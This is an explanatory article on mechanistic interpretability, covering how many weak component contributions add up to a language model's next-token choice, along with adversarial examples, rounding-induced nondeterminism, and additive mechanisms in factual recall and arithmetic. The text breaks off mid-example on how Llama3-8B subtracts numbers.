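# How many weak internal signals combine to produce unexpected neural network decisions

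## How a network's parts add up to an output

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications, using numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted on examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. It can surprise its users by completing a sentence wrongly or changing its answer after a trivial rewording. The score behind such an output is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, most of them small and some negative, and in many of the cases that researchers have studied closely, no single part of the network is responsible for the result.

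Researchers study these sums in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network computes by examining its weights and internal values. Much of the vocabulary comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the arithmetic of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a series of additions to a running total. The paper deals mainly with toy models of one or two layers, but the additive form also applies to large ones.

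A *component* is any part of a network whose output one can measure or change separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

### One prompt through a transformer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the sensible next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it convenient for this sort of work.

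The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of that position's *residual stream*. Every layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. A layer can delete earlier content only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

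Attention heads move information from one position to another. At the last token, "to", a head multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a query vector. It multiplies the stream at every position so far by another matrix to get a key vector for each. The dot product of the query with each key, scaled by a constant, gives each position a score. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "to". Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that place an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it forward. They called these heads name movers.

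Each layer's heads are followed by a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed curve. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales that neuron's output vector. The scaled vectors are added to the stream, so the MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 neurons in each layer.

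The model predicts the next token from the final position's vector alone. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each column yields one number, its token's *logit*. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The program that runs the model then picks a token, either by always taking the highest-scoring one or by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Under sampling, a token with a probability of 2% comes up about once in fifty draws, so an unexpected output may be due to chance alone.

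Softmax depends only on differences between logits. An output's *margin* is its logit minus the logit of its strongest rival. If the margin is M, the output is e^M times as probable as that rival, and its two-way probability, meaning its probability if those two were the only options, is 1/(1 + e^−M). Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 for the correct name over the other name, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. A margin of 3.56 corresponds to a two-way probability of 97%, but the correct name's average probability in the full vocabulary was only 49% because thousands of other tokens also received some probability.

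Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) object in *Summing Up The Facts* that the margin between "Mary" and "John" doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all, which is half of the task. A component that raises both names' scores equally doesn't change the margin.

### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

Write x for the final vector at the last position, e for the starting vector there, a₁ to a₁₄₄ for what the heads added and m₁ to m₁₂ for what the MLPs added. Leaving out constant bias terms,

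x = e + (a₁ + … + a₁₄₄) + (m₁ + … + m₁₂).

Let w be the unembedding column for "Mary" minus the column for "John". Setting the rescaling step aside for a moment, the margin is the dot product w·x. The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so

margin = w·e + (w·a₁ + … + w·a₁₄₄) + (w·m₁ + … + w·m₁₂).

That gives 157 numbers, one for the starting vector and one for each head and MLP. Each number is that component's direct *contribution* to the margin, and this breakdown is called *direct logit attribution*. Positive contributions favour "Mary" and negative ones favour "John". The derivation holds however complicated a component is inside. A head's softmax and a neuron's activation function are both non-linear, but once the heads and MLPs have produced their vectors, the rest is addition and one linear map.

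Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this accounting on larger models. One was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each prompt listed twelve sentences labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", then a thirteenth to label. The sum of the terms matched the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats. (Nats measure the margin in natural logarithms, so each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The average margin was +0.68. Heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, heads in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. No single head contributed more than 0.2.

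Researchers can split the same sum into smaller terms. An MLP's term splits into one term per neuron, and Chughtai and colleagues split each head's term by the token from which the information came. Researchers can also split the sum by *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition, so these directions overlap.

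Dividing a network into smaller parts can give a very different account of its output, because a large component's small contribution may be the difference between large opposing contributions within it. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the final layer contributed only +0.7 logits overall. Within that layer, features related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5 logits, but other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of that.

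### Rescaling, baselines and effects through later layers

The derivation skipped the rescaling, which transformers apply just before the unembedding. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned gains. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, ρ. With the gains folded into w, the margin becomes

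margin = (w·e + Σ w·a + Σ w·m) / ρ.

For the run that produced x, this is exact, because ρ is known. It predicts the effect of removing a component less reliably, because all components together determine ρ, so removing one changes the divisor under every other term. If ρ fell by a tenth, each remaining contribution would grow by about 11%. Since ρ is always positive, changing it alone can widen or narrow one token's lead over another but cannot reverse it. Researchers usually hold the divisor fixed. In the example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, the terms then overshot the true margin of 4.31 logits by only 0.04. The divisor also varies somewhat between prompts, as Chughtai and colleagues observe, so the same head output can count for slightly more on one prompt than on another.

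Every contribution also needs a baseline. Adding 10 to all 50,000 logits would leave every probability unchanged, so a single logit is meaningful only relative to the others. A margin compares two tokens, while Chughtai and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. A component's output needs a baseline too. The product w·a measures a head's contribution relative to adding nothing. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the margin for "Mary" on every prompt, whoever gave the drink. Its contribution is 0.5 relative to zero, but 0 relative to its own average. The second figure is more useful for explaining why this particular prompt led to "Mary".

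Researchers also have to choose a reference value when they change a component instead of reading off its term in the sum. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another fixed value, then runs the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues decided against zero because they considered it arbitrary and thought later components might rely on the usual value. They used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keep the sentence structure and remove the information about who is who.

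A test by Gao and Gao shows how much the replacement value matters. They kept 67 heads that they considered responsible for the labelling and replaced the output of every other head at the last position. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the margin turned negative, and keeping a random set of 67 heads did no worse. When the replacements came from closely matched prompts, keeping a set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin, clearly more than keeping a random set did. From the first version alone, they would have had to conclude that the heads they chose mattered no more than random ones.

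*Patching* takes the replacement value from another specific input. For example, one could run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", store the output of one head, and insert it into the original run. The change in the margin measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through that head.

Patching also detects indirect effects, which direct logit attribution misses. A component has an indirect effect when it changes what later components compute, and this effect does not appear in the component's own term. In the Mary and John prompt, for example, some heads register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) carry that information to the last position, where it lowers the weight that the name movers place on "John". Wang and colleagues did not find these four among the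 heads with a large direct effect, but the margin dropped significantly when they altered the signal from these heads to the name movers.

Gao and Gao measured the same effect. Replacing the final sentence with one of the opposite class moved the margin by 1.33 nats, and the direct terms of the heads in layers 21–29 accounted for 0.36 nats of that, about a quarter. In a separate experiment, they patched the outputs of twenty heads that collect the label information, using values from a paired prompt that differed in the class of one sentence. These heads carried about 60% of the difference between the prompts. Only about a third of their effect reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through later heads and MLPs. Direct attribution assigns an output to the components that wrote it last, which may be some distance from where the information entered.

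A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 heads. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the model kept 87% of its average margin.

### Two hundred small components and one large one

In an invented example, a network chooses between outputs A and B. Two hundred components each contribute 0.02 to the margin for A, for a total of 4.00, and one more component contributes −3.49. The margin is therefore 0.51, which gives A a two-way probability of 62.5%. The example relies on two simplifying assumptions that seldom hold in real networks: the divisor stays fixed, and no component's output depends on any other's. Under these assumptions, setting a component to zero removes exactly its own term.

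| Components removed | Margin for A | Two-way probability of A | Higher-scoring output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 62.5% | A |
| One small component | 0.49 | 62.0% | A |
| 25 small components | 0.01 | 50.2% | A |
| 26 small components | −0.01 | 49.8% | B |
| The opposing component | 4.00 | 98.2% | A |

Each of the two hundred components is a *weak signal*, meaning that its contribution is small compared with the total it helps to form. Each multiplies the odds of A by about 1.02. Together they multiply the odds by 54.6, and the opposing component divides them by 32.8. Removing any one of the 201 components would leave the output unchanged, because removing a weak signal lowers the odds of A only slightly and removing the opposing component raises them.

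The 26th removal looks decisive largely because of the rule for picking a token. If the program always takes the higher score, removing the 26th component switches the output from A to B. If it samples instead, the same removal makes A half a percentage point less frequent, the same drop as from each of the removals just before it.

When components oppose each other, their shares of the margin can exceed 100% or be negative. One small component supplies 3.9% of the net 0.51, so the two hundred together supply 784% and the opposing one supplies −684%. Opposition on this scale may be common. In the single-author preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the signed contributions of neurons and attention channels in eighteen models and reports that the negative ones total a median of about seven times the net. His measure compares the predicted token with the vocabulary average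 rather than with a single rival, and the opposing contributions in his models are spread over a great many components. Individual attention heads can also oppose the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two in the last layers of GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name, and speculated that such heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

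## How many weak signals can decide together

In the example of two hundred small components, each component pushed the margin in the same direction by the same amount. Signals in real networks are seldom so consistent, and a component may favour the right answer on one input and the wrong one on the next. A signal can therefore be weak because it is unreliable, favouring the right answer only slightly more often than the wrong one, as well as because it is small. For example, a component that always adds 0.02 to the correct answer's margin is tiny but completely reliable, while one that adds or subtracts 2 and has the right sign 51% of the time is large but nearly useless on its own.

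### Ten thousand barely informative signals

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which almost all the evidence is unreliable. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of d features is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small positive number. Given the label, the features are independent. The classifier averages them and outputs the sign of the average.

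Suppose d is 10,000, η is 0.03 and the label is +1. A single feature is positive, and so points to the right label, with probability Φ(0.03) = 51.2%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The sum of all the features has a mean of 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. Its standard deviation is only √10,000 = 100, because independent errors partly cancel. The mean is therefore three standard deviations above zero, and the sum has the right sign with probability Φ(3) = 99.9%. In general, the accuracy is Φ(η√d), which gives 62% for 100 such features and 83% for 1,000.

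Pooling also makes the classifier fragile. Suppose an adversary, someone who alters the input to make the classifier fail, shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, so that each mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03. A single feature's accuracy falls only slightly, from 51.2% to 48.8%, but the average is now right only 0.1% of the time. The shift would be hard to notice on any one feature, because the feature's ordinary variation is about seventeen times as large.

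The task also contains one strong feature, which equals the label, say, 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of a value of +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary. To do better than 95%, a classifier has to let the weak features override the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy against an adversary who can shift every feature by 2η.

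That trade-off follows from how they built the data, and real tasks may not have it. But they saw something similar with linear classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly informative features. Training only on the more informative features produced a more robust classifier, and adding the rest back raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

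### What correlation takes away

The 99.9% depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that, once the label is fixed, every pair of signals has correlation r. The variance of the sum of n signals then consists of n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = [n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = r + (1 − r)/n.

Adding signals shrinks the second term but not the first. With r = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the variance is 0.0101 and the standard deviation is about 0.10, ten times its value under independence. Accuracy falls to Φ(0.03/0.1005), or about 62%.

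| Correlation between signals | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent signals | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 5,000 | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.033 | 909 | 81.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 99 | 61.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 10 | 53.8% |

These figures assume that the average still follows a normal distribution. At r = 0.01, even a million signals would reach only 61.8%, because no number of them can be more accurate together than 1/r = 100 independent signals. A correlation that small is also easy to miss, since telling it apart from zero for a single pair of signals takes roughly 40,000 examples.

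The components of a transformer do not necessarily make independent errors. They read the same residual stream, so one misleading word in the prompt may push many of them toward the same error. Agreement among a thousand components is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, unless one also knows how their errors are related.

### Small changes that all point the same way

The adversary's shift of 0.06 succeeds because it moves every feature in the same direction relative to the label. If each feature instead moved by 0.06 in a random direction, the average would typically change by 0.06/√10,000 = 0.0006, and accuracy would stay at 99.9%.

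*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this arithmetic to explain a weakness of image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a review of the competing explanations, the first proposal was that such inputs lie in rare pockets in the space of possible images. Later work undermined this idea by showing that they fill dense regions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a plain weighted sum has the same weakness, so explaining it requires no exotic property of deep networks.

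Suppose a linear classifier with weights w computes the score w·x from an input x of n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. If each number can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every number with a positive weight goes up by ε and every number with a negative weight goes down by ε. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With n = 100,000, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the rise is 7. If the score is the log-odds of a class, that multiplies the odds by about 1,100. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the score by only about 0.02, assuming weights of equal size.

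Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that many deep networks behave almost linearly. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. An ε of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change how GoogLeNet classified a photograph. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a much larger ε of 0.25, the method made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of images and a deeper network 89.4%, although people could still read the digits.

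They also tested whether the direction of the changes mattered. Training the deeper network on adversarial examples cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training it on images with random changes of up to the same size left that error rate between 86% and 90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

Two predictions that *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon* draws from the linear account hold only with qualifications: that every linear classifier is vulnerable, and that the problem gets worse as inputs gain dimensions. In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is linear, yet a shift of 0.06 does not affect it. Adding dimensions does not by itself increase vulnerability either. The term εmn grows with n, but the ordinary score w·x is also a sum of n terms and may grow just as fast. If each feature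 has a mean of 0.03, cancelling the average takes a shift of 0.03 per feature whether there are ten thousand features or a million. The required shift shrinks only if the classifier relies on features that become individually weaker as their number grows.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption that networks behave linearly near an input. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the score is exactly linear within each. If the assumption were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper reports that the line between them crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that the assumption is false. That seems right for strict linearity, but the slope may change only slightly at each boundary, so the number of crossings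 doesn't show how well a straight line approximates the score over the whole distance.

The success of the fast gradient sign method suggests that the linear approximation is often accurate enough to find changes that make a network answer wrongly. The summing of many small effects doesn't explain why training produces weights that an adversary can exploit this way. Proposed explanations include features that are predictive but fragile, and interference between features.

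### Near ties and rounding

Rounding errors also affect every part of the calculation, but no adversary aligns them against the leading token. They usually shift the margin very little, so they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied.

The AI company Thinking Machines showed the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. Its researchers gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large language model, a thousand times. They got 80 different texts, even though the program always took the highest-scoring token, a procedure called greedy decoding that would be expected to produce the same text every time. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

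The difference arose because computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. So the same request can produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines fixed the order regardless of batch size, all thousand texts were identical.

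Rounding changes which token greedy decoding picks exactly when it raises a rival token's logit, relative to the leading token's, by more than the original margin between them (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*).

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at one such flip. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. These probabilities correspond to a gap between the two words' logits of 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. The model ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits, which can store only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If the logits lay in that range, the gaps in the two runs differed by a single rounding step.

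Near ties are uncommon at any one token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports margins at 2.6 million positions from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The typical margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, and only about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie. Switching to another type of chip moved the margin by a median of 0.063 nats in BF16.

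Flips are correspondingly rare. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 1,405 steps with a margin below 0.05. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that changing the batch size flipped between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models with up to 14 billion parameters.

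A small risk at each token adds up over a long answer. Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance p of a flip at one token as half the probability that the margin is smaller than the shift, because only one of the shift's two directions favors the rival token. The chance of at least one flip in L tokens is then 1 − (1 − p)^L. In their data, the share of positions within x nats of a tie is roughly proportional to x, ranging from 0.06x to 0.17x. With a share of 0.1x and a shift of 0.063 nats, p is about 0.3%, so the chance of at least one flip is 60% within 300 tokens and 95% within 1,000. Across their models and benchmarks, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on at least two of three chip types. The formula's predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rates.

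Du and colleagues tested whether the margin or the size of the rounding error matters more. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 maths problems in BF16 and again in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. The two texts differed for 59 problems. At the first differing token, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two leading tokens were exactly tied. At comparable positions in the texts that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. The error built up through the layers was about the same in both groups. Recalculating only the two leading logits at higher precision, and only at steps with a margin below 0.001, raised the number of identical texts from 41 to 63.

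Near ties do not explain every flip. In 29 of the 59 cases the margin was 0.001 or more, and Du and colleagues attribute these to errors from earlier in the calculation. Chu and colleagues found that flips in four of their models were always swaps among the top three tokens. In the fifth, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, about a tenth of the alternatives ranked below fiftieth place, which near ties between the top tokens do not easily explain.

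Greater precision makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, matching the difference in step size, and they saw no flips in 32-bit arithmetic. But Cooper and colleagues, who used more text and three types of chip, found differences in up to 0.5% of problems even in 32-bit arithmetic. Near ties occur at every scale, so reducing the rounding error tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer.

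### What follows one changed token

The two runs differ only by rounding error until a token flips. Because a language model appends each token it generates to its own input, the runs then have different inputs, and attention heads at every later position can attend to the token that differs. From that point, the runs may differ in any way.

Chu and colleagues saw this change inside the models when they compared the keys and values that attention heads had stored for each token in a batched run with those from a reference run. The discrepancy stayed flat until the first differing token, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. They then corrected the batched run only at the tokens where it departed from the reference, replacing the token and its stored keys and values. In the four models they tested, an average of 0.9 to 2.4 corrections per text made the whole text identical to the reference,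 so almost all of the later disagreement had come from one or two tokens.

Changing the hardware or batch size can substantially change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always with greedy decoding. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a set of 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, or about three problems. The length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

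An average score can hide such changes. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between BF16 and FP16, the model solved 9 of 100 maths problems only in BF16 and 10 others only in FP16, so the total rose from 27 to 28. On a programming benchmark, by contrast, the two formats gave the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6% of problems, although only 26.2% of the texts were identical.

The effect of changing a token therefore depends on which token it is. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing certain single tokens with a likely alternative can significantly change the outcome of the text, but that most replacements affect only the wording. The model's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which tokens matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may be uncertain between "company" and "company's" when either would lead to the same answer.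 Its method instead substitutes a token, generates several continuations and checks whether the results change.

In mathematical text, the important choices are often about small symbols. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to choose where to branch into alternative solutions. On competition problems, 83% of those points fell within or just after a key reasoning step, and the most common tokens there included variables, digits and signs such as "=" and "−".

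Ordinary words can matter too. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened an internal direction that makes a Llama model favour common tokens. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The modified model wrote "invited", included the host and reached the right answer. The unmodified model had ranked the better word second or third. But the modification stayed in place for the rest of the text, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of that one word.

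When a language model controls other software, changing one token can soon lead to a different action. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) split each model's output into branches at a single token during simulated tasks and counted the tokens until the branches' actions first differed. The average was about 2 tokens in an online shop, 12 to 18 in a simulated household and 30 in a task that involved searching for answers.

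## Partial rules that add up: factual recall and arithmetic

In the artificial task with ten thousand features, every feature carried the same kind of evidence about one label, but the components of a language model often supply evidence about different parts of a question. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of country names. "Italy" belongs to both groups, so both sets of heads raise its score.

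Researchers have documented this kind of addition most thoroughly in factual recall and simple arithmetic. The main studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are weak by current standards, but later work has tested parts of their explanations on newer models.

### Two kinds of evidence about the Colosseum

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a research model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions:

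- Several components independently raise the logit of the correct answer, measured against the average over the vocabulary.
- These components have clearly different effects on the other tokens, which excludes a model that merely adds the same evidence twice.
- The effects coincide on the correct answer, even if some components, taken alone, favour another token.

Their toy example is a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One rule adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias of 1.5 favours "false". The margin for "true" is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 7. Neither rule tests directly for divisibility by 6, and the program answers "true" only when both apply.

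In Pythia-2.8b, they found four groups of components that combine in this way. *Subject heads* read from the subject, here the Colosseum, and raise the scores of words associated with it. When they applied one such head, in layer 17, to the model's internal vector for the Colosseum, the top tokens were "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". *Relation heads* read from "is in the country of" and raise the scores of countries in general. On the matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the strongest relation head raised "territory", "countries" and "England" more than "France". *Mixed heads* read from both the subject and the relation. The fourth group, the MLPs at the last token, raises the scores of many countries without singling out the correct one. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens these MLPs raised most were "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia".

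Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution to the correct answer into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens, then averaged each part over all prompts with the same relation. They classified a head as a subject head if the subject's part was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's part was more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise.

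Two mixed heads show how the sum can be right even when one of its terms is wrong. The table gives their contributions on the Colosseum prompt, in logits.

| Head | "Italy", from the subject | "Italy", from the relation | "Italy", total | "Rome", total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 | 0.938 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 | 1.206 |
| Both heads | 1.923 | 0.413 | 2.329 | 2.144 |

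The head in layer 26 alone would put "Rome" ahead of "Italy" by 0.134. The head in layer 23 puts "Italy" ahead by 0.319, so together they put "Italy" ahead by 0.185.

The same heads show that the labels are rough. On this prompt, the subject's part is 3.2 times the relation's for the head in layer 23 and 8.8 times for the head in layer 26. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the layer 26 head's ratio for "France" is 21, which would make it a subject head if it were classified on that prompt alone. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

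Subject heads also raise the logits of words that do not fit the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds substantial support for "basketball". Relation heads raise countries that have nothing to do with the subject. Both kinds of wrong answer therefore rank high. For the Colosseum, "Italy" came first in the whole vocabulary, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. For the university where Stephen Hawking was a professor, "Cambridge" came first, followed by "Edinburgh", "Manchester" and "Oxford". These wrong answers do little harm as long as the correct answer leads by a few logits. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models learn to add up several simple rules because these are easier to learn than one exact procedure.

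They also estimated how much each group matters. Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, but these shares leave out several components that lowered it. They then removed each group's direct contribution to the logits. On the seven prompts about countries, the model's average loss before removal was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60% for the correct answer. That probability fell to about 21% without the MLPs, 17% without the subject heads, 9% without the mixed heads and under 2% without the relation heads. The ranking differs by relation. For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, while removing the MLPs raised it by 483%.

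### Recall in later models

The four groups may not be as independent in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation but still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the player had already moved to the tokens of "plays the sport of". When they blocked that movement, the head raised much the same sports for every player.

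Direct logit attribution can't show by itself that a mechanism is additive, because its terms add up to the logit whatever the network does. A stronger test is to change the information available to the components and check whether the effects add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) applies this test to four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Qwen. The prompts concern facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should be followed by "Real Madrid", and the same prompt with 2020 by "Juventus".

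The year can affect the answer by two main routes. The last token can attend to the year directly, or it can attend to the tokens of Ronaldo's name after they have attended to the year. Niwa and colleagues opened each route alone, then both together, and measured how much the correct answer's margin rose compared with a model that could not use the year. The two separate gains added up to within 5% of the joint gain in three models and fell 7% short of it in the fourth. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on other tokens that could attend to the year.

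The routes' effects add together, but the processing within each route need not be additive. When Niwa and colleagues transferred the direct signal about the year from one prompt to another, it restored up to 49% of the difference in margin, but at most 1% when they held the MLPs at the last token fixed. The heads delivered the year, but the MLPs had to process it before it favoured a particular club. The study covers a single English prompt format in which the year comes first, so the routes may contribute differently with other wordings.

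The contributions also arrive in a particular order. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took the last token's vector from a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it at the same layer of a prompt about the capital of France. Inserting it in the middle layers tended to produce "French", which combines the inserted relation with the original country. Inserting it in the late layers tended to produce "Japanese". Across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the country or other item did. Pythia-2.8b seems to fit this order. Chughtai and colleagues' three leading relation heads are in layers 13, 14 and 18, and their three leading mixed heads are in layers 22, 23 and 26. The order makes no difference to a plain sum, but it makes indirect effects possible.

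Information about the relation is also spread over many heads in newer models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers on the separate contributions of attention heads in four Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers identified the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time, compared with 75% to 87% when given the combined attention output. This shows what an outside classifier can extract from the heads, which may differ from what the model itself uses.

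### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic in a way that falls between following a general procedure, such as subtracting in columns, and recalling sums from training data. They studied several models, chiefly Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to about a thousand as one token, so it has to produce the answer to "226 - 68 =" in a single step.

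Neurons in the first MLP detect simple properties of each number. One neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From about layer 16 onward, the MLPs at that position produce the answer.

One neuron in layer 24 becomes highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of tokens for numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore supports the correct answer, 158, along with other numbers in the range. Some neurons respond to the remainder when the result is divided by a small number, or to a pattern in the result's digits. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as whether 226 is even, and often supply information to later neurons without raising the answer's score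 themselves.

Together, such rules can single out one number. In an invented example, three neurons respond to this subtraction, and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its rule.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
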